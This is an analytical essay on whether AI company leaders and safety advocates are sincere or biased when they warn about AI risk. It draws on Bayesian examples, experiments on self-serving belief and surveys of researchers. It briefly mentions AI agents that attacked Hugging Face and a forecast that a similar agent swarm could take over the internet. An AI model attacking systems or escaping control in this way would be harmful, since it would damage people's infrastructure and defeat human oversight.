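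Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has answered the charge of bias by pointing to his own record. In 2001 he told his main financial supporter, who was paying him to speed up AI development, that an AI's goals might be a problem. In the early 2020s he decided that technical research would not succeed in time, and the institute turned to warning the public. He has also said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. Supporters evidently stayed through both changes. But he became more pessimistic each time, so the changes don't show whether supporters would have stayed if he had decided that the danger was small.

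### Pretence and sincere exaggeration

An executive who privately puts the risk at 1% but tells a journalist 10% is making a strategic statement. An advocate who sincerely believes the risk is 10%, when the evidence supports 1%, may have a motivated belief. Critics of AI warnings often move from one accusation to the other, though the two require different evidence. Private messages and old records can show that someone misstated their view, but someone who sincerely exaggerates the risk will have said the same thing in private. Detecting sincere exaggeration would require comparing that person's estimate with those of people who know as much and have less at stake.

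Regulatory capture doesn't require either fault. A chief executive could estimate the danger accurately and still ask for the safety rules that do rivals the most harm. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), said that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like, and so "prevent competition". If he is right, legislators should scrutinize the details of any proposal, but his claim would give them no evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

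Some sceptics accept that the warnings are sincere. Prasad has no doubt that people who say AI might kill everyone believe it, and that people who say it will cure cancer in five years do too. He compares both groups to medical researchers whose predictions he has watched fail, such as Francis Collins, who expected doctors to be using genetic tests to choose blood pressure pills by 2015. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on years of judging companies' statements to conclude that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". A reporter's impression is weak evidence, but there is stronger evidence that the warnings are sincere.

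### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the warnings are not a pretence. His reasons were that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

On the first point he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. He also looks at the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Three people are weak evidence,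 but their views don't fit well with the theory that alarm comes from owning an AI company. Academics benefit somewhat when their field is considered important, because it brings them students and grants, but they don't gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation unless they own shares.

Alexander's best evidence comes from Amodei's past. On 27 October 2013, Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, and the record runs to 62 pages. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley remembered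 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeatedly asking how the company could raise more money and win.

The 2017 plan looks a lot like the one Amodei published nine years later, so he can hardly have invented the fear, or the idea of a coordinated slowdown, to help sell Anthropic's shares. He could still have timed its publication with the listing in mind, even if his belief is sincere.

It is harder to show that the plots would be foolish. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Smith (2026) imagined a salesman offering a microwave oven that few people would buy. It cooks perfectly, but it leaves the whole family unable to work and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying humanity. Big Technology also argues that warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because they encourage politicians to halt AI development just when the companies need fast growth to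 justify their valuations.

Investors were alarmed at first. On 14 September, the first day of trading after Amodei's essay, Nvidia fell 3%, Intel fell 6% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reported that an index of chip companies lost 6%. Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because the safety debate made it an "ill-advised moment".

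But those prices don't measure the effect on Anthropic or OpenAI, since neither had shares on a stock exchange. Chipmakers lose sales if AI companies train fewer models, but the AI companies would save money and could keep selling the models they have. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, noted that shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose that day, as investors began to favour companies that might profit from spending less. Two months later Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion. Nobody knows what it would have been worth if Amodei had kept quiet, so a critic can still argue that the warnings helped.

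Even if plots to exaggerate the dangers of AI would be foolish, that is only evidence against deliberate exaggeration. Someone who sincerely believes an exaggerated warning has no such plan, and may believe it even though it is bad for business.

### What sincerity leaves open

Sincere people can still underrate the risk of their own project. Alexander uses a 2013 debate to show that Amodei feared AI before he had a company. But Amodei's belief that Anthropic should build AI anyway is newer, and it is the one his present position gives him most reason to hold. The debate can't show whether he reached that belief impartially, and he may also underestimate the risk.

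The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried about alignment. He thinks this makes the problem worse, because when such careful people build AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Critics also ask why people who believe the warnings keep building AI. Evidence that these people are sincere can't answer that question, because it is about their conduct.

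Amodei's view of timing shows how hard such judgements are to assess. He now wants to slow down, but he thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. He argues that 2023 models could not act on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but it also suited a young company that a pause would have kept from catching up with OpenAI. Nothing in his record shows whether he would have found it as persuasive if he had been working at a university.

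The argument from past statements also applies to optimists. In November 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, attacked the case that AI will cause human extinction. Some readers accused the founders of motivated reasoning. Matthew Barnett replied that he had argued against fears of AI in hundreds of posts and conversations since at least 2023, long before he thought of starting a company. If Amodei's early fears clear him of inventing a danger for profit, Barnett's record should also clear him of inventing a reassurance. Both may have gone into business because of what they already believed, as the selection account predicts, but at least one of them is badly wrong about the danger.

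Barnett acknowledged that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does from his. But, like the Anthropic employee who discussed equity with Carlsmith, he thinks friends and colleagues matter more than money. He pointed out that a single essay does far less for his wealth than the time he spends building the company. Another reader answered that someone who wants to keep seeing themselves as good and consistent may give up a lot to do so.

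### When a belief's origin matters

Any belief about AI can easily be explained by a motive. Developers may be calm because they want to protect sales, or alarmed because alarm is good advertising. Advocates may be alarmed because they want to protect donations, or become calm because they want a job at an AI company. Like the charge of denial, this kind of explanation can't be tested, because it fits every possible belief. Accusations of bias also tend to provoke more accusations. Zvi complained in his October 2026 newsletter *AI #189* that opponents of AI safety were attacking anyone connected with it to turn the subject into a partisan fight.

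These accusations rarely address what people disagree about. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both thought human extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about how fast more powerful AI would arrive and whether people could recover from its failures. *Why They Disagree* covers guests' public arguments, including unstated premises that the models inferred, and makes no claims about why anyone argued as they did. Wishes can also easily influence forecasts.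 Still, a listener can examine LeCun's reasons for expecting slow progress without knowing anything about his finances.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. A geologist may look for oil under a field because she dreamed about it, and the oil may still be there. Her dream is no evidence either way, so her belief should be judged by a survey of the field.

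A belief's origin matters when someone asks others to take their word for it. If a faulty smoke alarm goes off every day at noon, hearing it then is no evidence that the house is burning or that it is safe, because the alarm would have gone off either way. Similarly, if an advocate would have believed in a high risk whatever the truth, their belief is no evidence of how high the risk is. Both interests and evidence influence what most people believe, so how much to trust their warnings depends on how much more likely they would be to give one if it were true than if it were false.

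### How much a warning should count

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is unsafe, and its developers can call it safe or warn about it. If the system is safe, they call it safe with probability 0.95. If it is unsafe, they still call it safe with probability 0.70, because they may have missed the problem, talked themselves out of it or decided to hide it. After hearing that the system is safe, the outsider should put the chance that it is unsafe at

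(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.14 / 0.90 ≈ 16%

The reassurance has lowered the estimate by only about four points, because the developers would probably have given it anyway. A warning is worth much more. They would warn about an unsafe system with probability 0.30 and a safe one with probability 0.05, so a warning raises the estimate to

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%

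That calculation assumes that warnings are bad for business, so developers rarely give false ones. If warnings help business, developers might warn about a safe system with probability 0.20. A warning would then raise the estimate only to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.16), or 27%. The table shows how both statements become less informative as false alarms become more common.

| Chance of a warning if the system is safe | Estimated risk after a warning | Estimated risk after a reassurance |
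|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 16% |
| 0.20 | 27% | 18% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, developers are as likely to warn about a safe system as an unsafe one, so their warnings are not evidence of danger and the outsider should ignore them.

Much of the dispute about motives is over these rates. Burry and Marx think false alarms are common because they benefit developers, while Smith and Alexander think they are rare because they bring no such benefit. Critics who accuse developers of complacency are mainly concerned with the 0.70 chance that developers will call an unsafe system safe. Each argument could be partly right, since a company might exaggerate the power of AI in general and play down the faults of the model it is about to release.

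If developers are reluctant to give warnings, the warnings they do give are more convincing. Suppose they warn about 10% of unsafe systems and 1% of safe ones. A warning would then raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that a system is unsafe from 20% to 71%. But developers would stay silent about 90% of unsafe systems, so the outsider would seldom receive this evidence.

The same calculation applies to safety advocates. If an organisation warned about 99% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, its warning should raise the estimated chance that a system is unsafe only from 20% to about 22%. If it called a system safe, the estimate should fall from 20% to about 2%. A reassurance from people whose income depends on the danger is therefore much stronger evidence than one from the developer, though it is probably much harder to get.

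Nobody has measured these rates for real developers. The warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm, but one case can't show how common false alarms are. An AI system can also be unsafe without causing an accident that reveals it. The rates presumably vary with the setting, since the same researcher may speak differently to a customer, a senator and an anonymous survey.

Amodei has worried about AI since 2013, which makes a cynical motive for his warnings less likely but also means he may be inclined to worry about almost any powerful system. His change of mind is more informative than his general concern. He saw little point in a pause in 2023 but wanted a slowdown in 2026, so something must have changed his view. He cites AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face.

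Agreement among companies can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If two developers with the rates in the table's first row examined a system independently and both warned about it, the outsider's estimate should rise to 90%, but it should stay at 60% if the second merely repeated the first. Within a day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. Altman may have reached the same view independently, but he may also have been responding to a rival or to public anger after Coxon's resignation.

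These discounts apply only to claims that people have to take on trust. Investigators can study what OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, whatever Amodei hoped to gain by mentioning the attack. His forecast that a similar swarm could take over the internet within a year depends on his judgement, so it matters much more whether he has a reason to overstate it.

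## Does having a stake change sincere beliefs?

If having a stake biases people's judgement, those who acquire one by chance should change their beliefs, whereas if selection alone explains developers' beliefs, acquiring a stake should have no effect because the beliefs came first. Researchers can't assign jobs at AI companies at random to test this. But economists and psychologists have randomly given people smaller stakes in debating tournaments, mock lawsuits and laboratory games, then paid them to report what they really thought. Others have studied how people with a large stake in an industry spent their own money.

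### Debaters who don't choose their side

Organisers of debating tournaments randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion, so the two sides should start with the same opinions on average. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Most were students, and on average they had been debating for more than two years. They learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and then debated for an hour. The 19 motions included breaking up technology companies and regretting the EU's freedom of movement.

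Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement was true, where its truth would help one side. For the motion on free movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The debaters also estimated how likely it was that the motion's supporters would win at least half of the debates in other rooms. Their own skill couldn't affect those debates, so this estimate measured their confidence in the case itself.

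The researchers paid for accuracy. A debater who gave a statement a probability of r won a cash prize with probability

1 − (R − r)²

where R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who answered 80% would win 96% of the time if the statement was true and 36% of the time if it was false. Under this rule people have the best chance of winning if they report what they believe, so a debater who kept up a pose for the researchers would lose money on average.

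At the start of each tournament, before anyone knew the motions, debaters who would later support a motion and those who would oppose it gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, supporters' factual beliefs were 7.2 percentage points more favourable to the motion than opponents'. Supporters were also 5.9 points more confident than opponents that the supporting side would win in the other rooms. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If both sides moved equally, a typical debater shifted by about half the gap.

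Hearing the other side for an hour made little difference to the gap between the two sides. Afterwards it was 5.1 points in factual beliefs and 7.9 in confidence, and neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, because they could list more arguments for their opponents than before. At the two online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts again on the second day. Four-fifths of the gap measured after the debates remained, although the debaters had argued about other subjects in between.

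Debaters with different politics also disagreed about the facts before the debates, by 4.6 points, but this gap shrank to 1.4 points afterwards. Many were arguing against their own political side, so the debate gave them no reason to defend it. Disagreement seems to last longer when people have to keep arguing for their position.

Larger payments for accuracy did not clearly reduce the bias. At the online tournaments, the prize for each question was either €5 or €50, chosen at random. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the small prize and 5.0 with the large one, but that difference could easily be chance. The estimates are so noisy that the larger prize could have removed more than half of either gap without the researchers detecting it. The bias also cost debaters little money. Even with the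 €50 prize, they could expect to win only about €2 less than the adjudicators, who had no side and answered the same questions slightly better.

More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs as less experienced ones, but just as much in their confidence. The adjudicators, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted both gaps fairly well, though they somewhat overestimated the one in factual beliefs. People in the debating world evidently know about these biases but still have them.

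Moral commitments moved less than beliefs about facts. The debaters also divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The 2019 version of *Self-Persuasion*, based on the first two tournaments, reported that they gave more to causes on their own side. In the data from all four tournaments, the difference before the debates was small enough to be chance, though a modest one appeared afterwards. The size of the bias varied widely between motions. The gap in factual beliefs was three times the average for the motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and close to zero for some others.

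Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that laboratory researchers chose topics where the effect would be easy to find, and that journals preferred large results. One of those earlier studies, by Chen and Gesche in 2017, used a financial stake, which is closer to having equity. They offered some of their 99 subjects a commission for recommending a particular asset to another person. Those subjects were 17 percentage points more likely to choose the asset when investing for themselves.

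### Reading a case file from one side

A stake can influence how people read evidence even if they never have to make a speech. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had half an hour to agree on a settlement, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they failed, the driver had to pay what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file, which was $30,560. Before negotiating, each person guessed the award and could earn a small bonus for being close.

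Everybody knew their role by the time the bargaining began, but half the pairs learned it before reading the file, and the other half only after reading it and making their private guesses. The two members of a pair disagreed much more in those guesses, by roughly one standard deviation, when they had known their roles while reading. They also failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the other pairs. If people merely exaggerated as a bargaining tactic, the order should not have affected their private guesses. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that the design is based on the idea that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

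*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same lawsuit with business students whose course grades depended on the outcome. Among the 26 pairs who negotiated without special instructions, the plaintiff's guess at the award exceeded the defendant's by an average of almost $22,000. In earlier experiments, the researchers had warned people about the bias, but the warning made no difference. Those who heard it expected the bias in their opponents and thought they were immune.

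The 1995 result has held up only in part. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers in a laboratory and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role before reading. But the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical tests favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The biases in beliefs were also smaller, on average about half the size of those in the original. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success, because the results were in the same direction as in the original and people's self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the failures to settle.

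Complicated evidence leaves more room for a stake to bias beliefs. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people negotiate a wage as either a union or an employer. Each side's idea of a fair wage favored that side more when the negotiators had more background information about the dispute. The bias shrank after bargaining, but it did not clearly shrink in the debating study.

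It is less certain that wishes cause any of this. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people with an assigned side read the evidence after hearing that the judge had already decided the case, so they had nothing left to win. Their own verdicts still leaned towards their side. Spamann (2024) prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias outlasts the role and any motive that came with it. On this account, people make sense of conflicting evidence by settling on one coherent story, and a role determines which story they start with. The debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and may have forgotten that they had gone looking for it. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, that imbalance explained 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence.

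For anyone deciding whether to trust an AI developer, a bias that comes from the developer's role is an influence effect whether or not the developer wants the belief to be true. But the remedy depends on whether such a wish is involved. A researcher who sold all their shares or left the company would no longer have the motive, but might still believe the story they had come to accept in that role.

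### Fear and ambiguous evidence

The effect of wishes on beliefs is easier to isolate when people have no case to argue. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, showed people simple patterns and paid them to identify each one correctly. In the first experiment, stripes tilted slightly left or right appeared for 150 milliseconds. In some rounds a left tilt meant the person might get an electric shock within the next few seconds, and in others a right tilt did. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, so letting fear influence an answer could only lose them money.

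People were less accurate when the correct answer was the frightening one. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the shock with a loss of money and tried other visual tasks.

| Threat | Task | Participants | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 60 | 4.1 |
| Loss of £0.10 or £5 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 221 | 16.5 |
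| Loss of £1 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patterns | 426 | 4.3 |
| Loss of £1 | Say which colour is commoner among 100 dots | 407 | 8.5 |

Across the four experiments, people recognised 78% of the harmless patterns and 70% of the threatening ones. Individuals differed consistently, and some leaned towards the threatening answer instead.

Engelmann and colleagues had written down a model of what they expected. A person chooses how far to distort a belief by weighing the relief it brings against the cost of being wrong, and the resulting amount of wishful thinking is

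W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here Z is how bad the shock or loss would be, q is the probability of that shock or loss if the threatening pattern appears, and σ is how much the person suffers from dread. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of believing something against the evidence, which is greater when the evidence is clear. The model therefore predicts more wishful thinking when the evidence is ambiguous, when the threat is larger and when the prize is smaller.

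Only the prediction about ambiguity held throughout. In the shock experiment, accuracy fell by about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and 8 points for the hardest. Increasing the threatened loss from £0.10 to £5 made people report more anxiety but had no clear effect on their bias. Raising the prize did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments, even when the larger prize was 200 times the smaller. People took longer and said they concentrated harder, but they had no more evidence to look at. In the dot task, they could keep looking at the dots and even count them, and a larger prize reduced the bias among those who used the extra time to become more accurate.

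In theories such as Bénabou's model of group denial, people deny more when denial harms them less. The experiments support the general idea that dread distorts belief, but give little sign that people distort their beliefs less when doing so would harm them more. Paying people for accuracy seems to work by getting them to gather better evidence, which they can do only when it is available.

A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared threatened losses with possible gains. The bias appeared again for losses but not for gains, where people were if anything too pessimistic. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly offered gains, which may be why their results were so mixed. The hope of getting rich may therefore not make developers optimistic in the same way that fear does, though shares they already own may feel like something to lose.

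### Bankers, advisers and squatters

Experiments use small stakes and last minutes or days. Field studies can follow people whose careers depend on a belief, but researchers can rarely choose who has the stake.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) examines whether mortgage managers saw the American housing crash coming. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong took 400 managers from the guest list of a 2006 industry conference and looked up their homes in public property records. For comparison, they also looked up the homes of 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property and 400 analysts who followed companies outside the housing industry. Some groups of managers bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones during the boom, and their property did worse than that of the comparison groups.

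These purchases are better evidence that the managers were sincere than that the job made them optimistic, since they may have been optimistic before they took it. Large bonuses may also have led them to buy expensive homes whatever they expected prices to do. Schwardmann and colleagues note that the losses were worst among people in sales, who had to persuade others. This fits better with the idea that the job influenced their beliefs, though sales may also attract optimists.

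Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found something similar among financial advisers, who put their own savings into the same underperforming funds that paid them commission. Their advice was bad, but they believed it and were not trying to cheat their clients.

Chance once gave people a large and lasting stake. In the early 1980s, poor families occupied land on the edge of Buenos Aires. The government later tried to buy it for them. Some of the legal owners accepted compensation and others fought in court, so some families received titles and their neighbours did not. Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007) found that years later, the families with titles held beliefs more favourable to markets, such as that people can succeed on their own. These families may have wanted to believe they deserved their luck, or owning a house may have taught them something true about their own prospects.

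### Sponsored medical research

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on paid experts. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies reported favourable results for effectiveness 27% more often and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference, since sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients at random and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment.

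This pattern can arise even if no researcher's beliefs change. The sponsor can compare its drug with a weak rival, or with a good one at too low a dose, in an otherwise sound trial. It can leave disappointing trials unpublished. It may also pay mainly for trials it expects to succeed, and choose investigators who already think well of the drug. The review measured what the papers reported, and nobody asked the researchers what they privately thought. The tobacco scientists showed that people can work for an industry without believing what it wants them to believe.

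One of the review's findings does bear on judgement. Sponsored papers' conclusions agreed with their own results less often than those of other papers, because the authors described the results too favorably. But a company's employees may have edited the wording, so even this could be strategic rather than sincere. The review gives readers good reason to discount sponsored conclusions, but it is poor evidence of why the conclusions are skewed.

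### When different starting points look like bias

Much of the best-known research on motivated reasoning doesn't rule out another explanation for its results. In a typical study, people with opposing political views read the same evidence, and each side finds the part that supports it more convincing. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, pointed out that people who only wanted the truth could respond the same way if they began with different beliefs about which sources are credible.

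Suppose two readers see a study reporting that a method of controlling AI works. The first thought beforehand that there was an 80% chance it works, and the second thought 20%. Both believe that half of all such studies are sound and give the right answer, while the other half are worthless and give either answer at random. The first reader should now put the chance that this study is sound at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 62%

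and the second should put it at 0.10 / 0.35, or 29%. Each has reasoned correctly, but an observer who saw only their ratings would probably accuse both of bias.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) extended this criticism in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*. Experimenters can randomly assign the article a person reads but not the person's party, and members of different parties already hold different beliefs. Those beliefs could explain any difference in how they react. In some well-known studies of optimism, people seemed to ignore bad news about their own future. Engelmann and colleagues note that critics have similarly explained these findings as ordinary updating from different starting beliefs.

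Assigning the stake at random removes this problem, because people with and without the stake then start with the same beliefs on average. The debating study, the lawsuit experiments and the pattern experiments all did this. The pattern experiments could also compare each person with themselves, because the frightening tilt kept changing sides. The Argentine land titles were assigned in a way that was close to random, but the mortgage managers, financial advisers and medical researchers all chose their positions. As Spamann notes, so did the practising lawyers whose forecasts lean towards their own clients.

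Tappin and colleagues have also described a flaw that random assignment can itself introduce. If an experimenter asks someone to defend a claim, the person may infer that the claim has some merit. Debaters are unlikely to do this, because they know that chance decided their side and are used to it. The objection applies more to the commission experiment, since some subjects may have guessed that an asset with a commission was a good one.

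### How far this carries over to AI developers

These experiments show that being given a side can change sincere beliefs within 15 minutes, even in clever people who know about the effect. They don't show that this happens to every belief, and the most careful studies tend to find the smallest effects. If a developer whose evidence supported a 20% risk of catastrophe shifted by half the debaters' gap in factual beliefs, their estimate would be about 16%. A shift of that size could change a close decision about whether to release a model, but it could not account for the gap between Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5% and Soares's figure of over 90%.

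Developers' stakes are far larger than those in the experiments, and the evidence doesn't show how bias changes with stakes that large. Raising the threatened loss from £0.10 to £5 had no clear effect in the pattern experiment, though £5 and $44 million may well differ in ways that £0.10 and £5 do not. Shares could bias people by giving them a side, more than through their exact value. In that case an employee with $1 million would be about as biased as one with $100 million, and modest cuts in equity would do little to reduce bias.

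How long someone argues for a position probably matters more. A debater argues for a motion once and may oppose a similar one the next day, while an AI company's policy director may defend the same position to senators, journalists and relatives for years. Such repetition seemed to sustain the debaters' disagreement. Nobody has randomly assigned people a side for years, so the effect might keep growing or level off after the first week. If arguing causes the shift in belief, it should most affect people who speak for the company, including its chief executive, and have less effect on an engineer with the same shares who rarely discusses the subject. Researchers who look for dangers and campaigners who warn the public might likewise become more alarmed.

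Slow feedback also makes the bias harder to correct. Babcock and colleagues doubted that even lawyers would learn from experience, because they would have to lose many cases before suspecting their own judgement, and would blame unfair judges first. Frequent feedback doesn't always correct the bias either. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study of managers who stayed overconfident by misremembering how well they had done. An AI developer who is wrong about extinction doesn't get repeated feedback at all.

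The results on ambiguity suggest that developers' judgement is most at risk on questions they cannot settle by checking further. A developer who cares whether a model can write a working program can keep testing it until the answer is clear, as in the dot task. Whether a much more capable successor would stay under control is more like the tilted stripes that vanish after 150 milliseconds. A developer can care intensely about getting that question right, and may even expect to die if the answer is wrong, but cannot keep checking.

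## Do developers believe differently from comparable outsiders?

AI company staff should answer surveys differently from researchers elsewhere if working at the company changes people's beliefs, or if the company attracts people who already have unusual beliefs. Several surveys allow this comparison. Company researchers trust AI companies more than academics do and are more likely to think the public worries too much, but the two groups' forecasts are fairly similar.

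### Trust and worry

Between 14 August and 31 October 2024, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) explains that Pew found these experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Pew could not weight the answers to match the whole profession because there are no definitive figures on who is in it.

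McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Both groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the company experts were not simply more trusting in general.

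*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey from University College London. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The analysis covers 4,260 respondents (4.3% of those invited), 77% of whom worked at universities or research organisations.

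Researchers at companies were more likely than the others to agree that "members of the public worry too much about the risks of AI". The groups hardly differed on many other questions. Similar shares of each group thought that most people don't understand the potential risks, and that computer scientists are the best people to judge them. Among academics, 47% wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training models on anyone's work, as did 43% of company researchers.

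When researchers were asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 7% of those at companies and 4% of those at universities named hype. Jobs were the top worry for 9% of company researchers and 7% of university researchers. Almost no company researchers named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. Company staff have an interest in playing down all three concerns, so only the difference on environmental damage is in the direction expected from self-interest.

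Half of the respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, a position that 29% of all respondents supported and four in ten opposed (Tech Brew, 2025). They were also more likely to name extinction or loss of control as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed), though the people with this worry may not be the same ones who wanted fast development.

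### Forecasts

Only 3% of the researchers in the London survey named existential risk as their main worry, but that doesn't mean the rest thought it negligible. The research group AI Impacts instead asked researchers to estimate its probability. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 10% replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the average estimate was 18%.

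Scott Alexander used this survey to argue that people with no company to promote are just as alarmed. The previous round is more useful for comparing insiders with outsiders. In 2023, when 15% of those invited replied, the median answer was at least 5% both in industry and in academia, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the typical industry researcher was evidently not dismissing the danger.

Worried people might have been more likely to reply, but the invitation did not mention risk. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median as everyone else. Self-selection can have a large effect when people know the subject in advance. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk put the risk at about 50% on average beforehand.

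The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers every month. It also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found few systematic differences between industry staff and other experts. However, the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

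The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. Superforecasters said 2047. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives forecasts of when AI will succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. Staff with shares have a reason to expect fast progress, but the superforecasters, who were chosen only for their accuracy, expected both milestones sooner than the experts did.

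The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. Someone who thought rapid progress almost impossible would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose that scenario. After criticism from a blogger called titotal, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in the post *Introducing LEAP*.

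*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares AI company employees with economists and superforecasters. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) paid people to complete a survey that took about eight hours. They contacted 4,866 experts and analysed answers from 121, or 2.5%. These were 69 economists, 25 policy researchers and 27 employees of companies that develop or apply leading AI models. Most results combine the last two groups as "AI experts".

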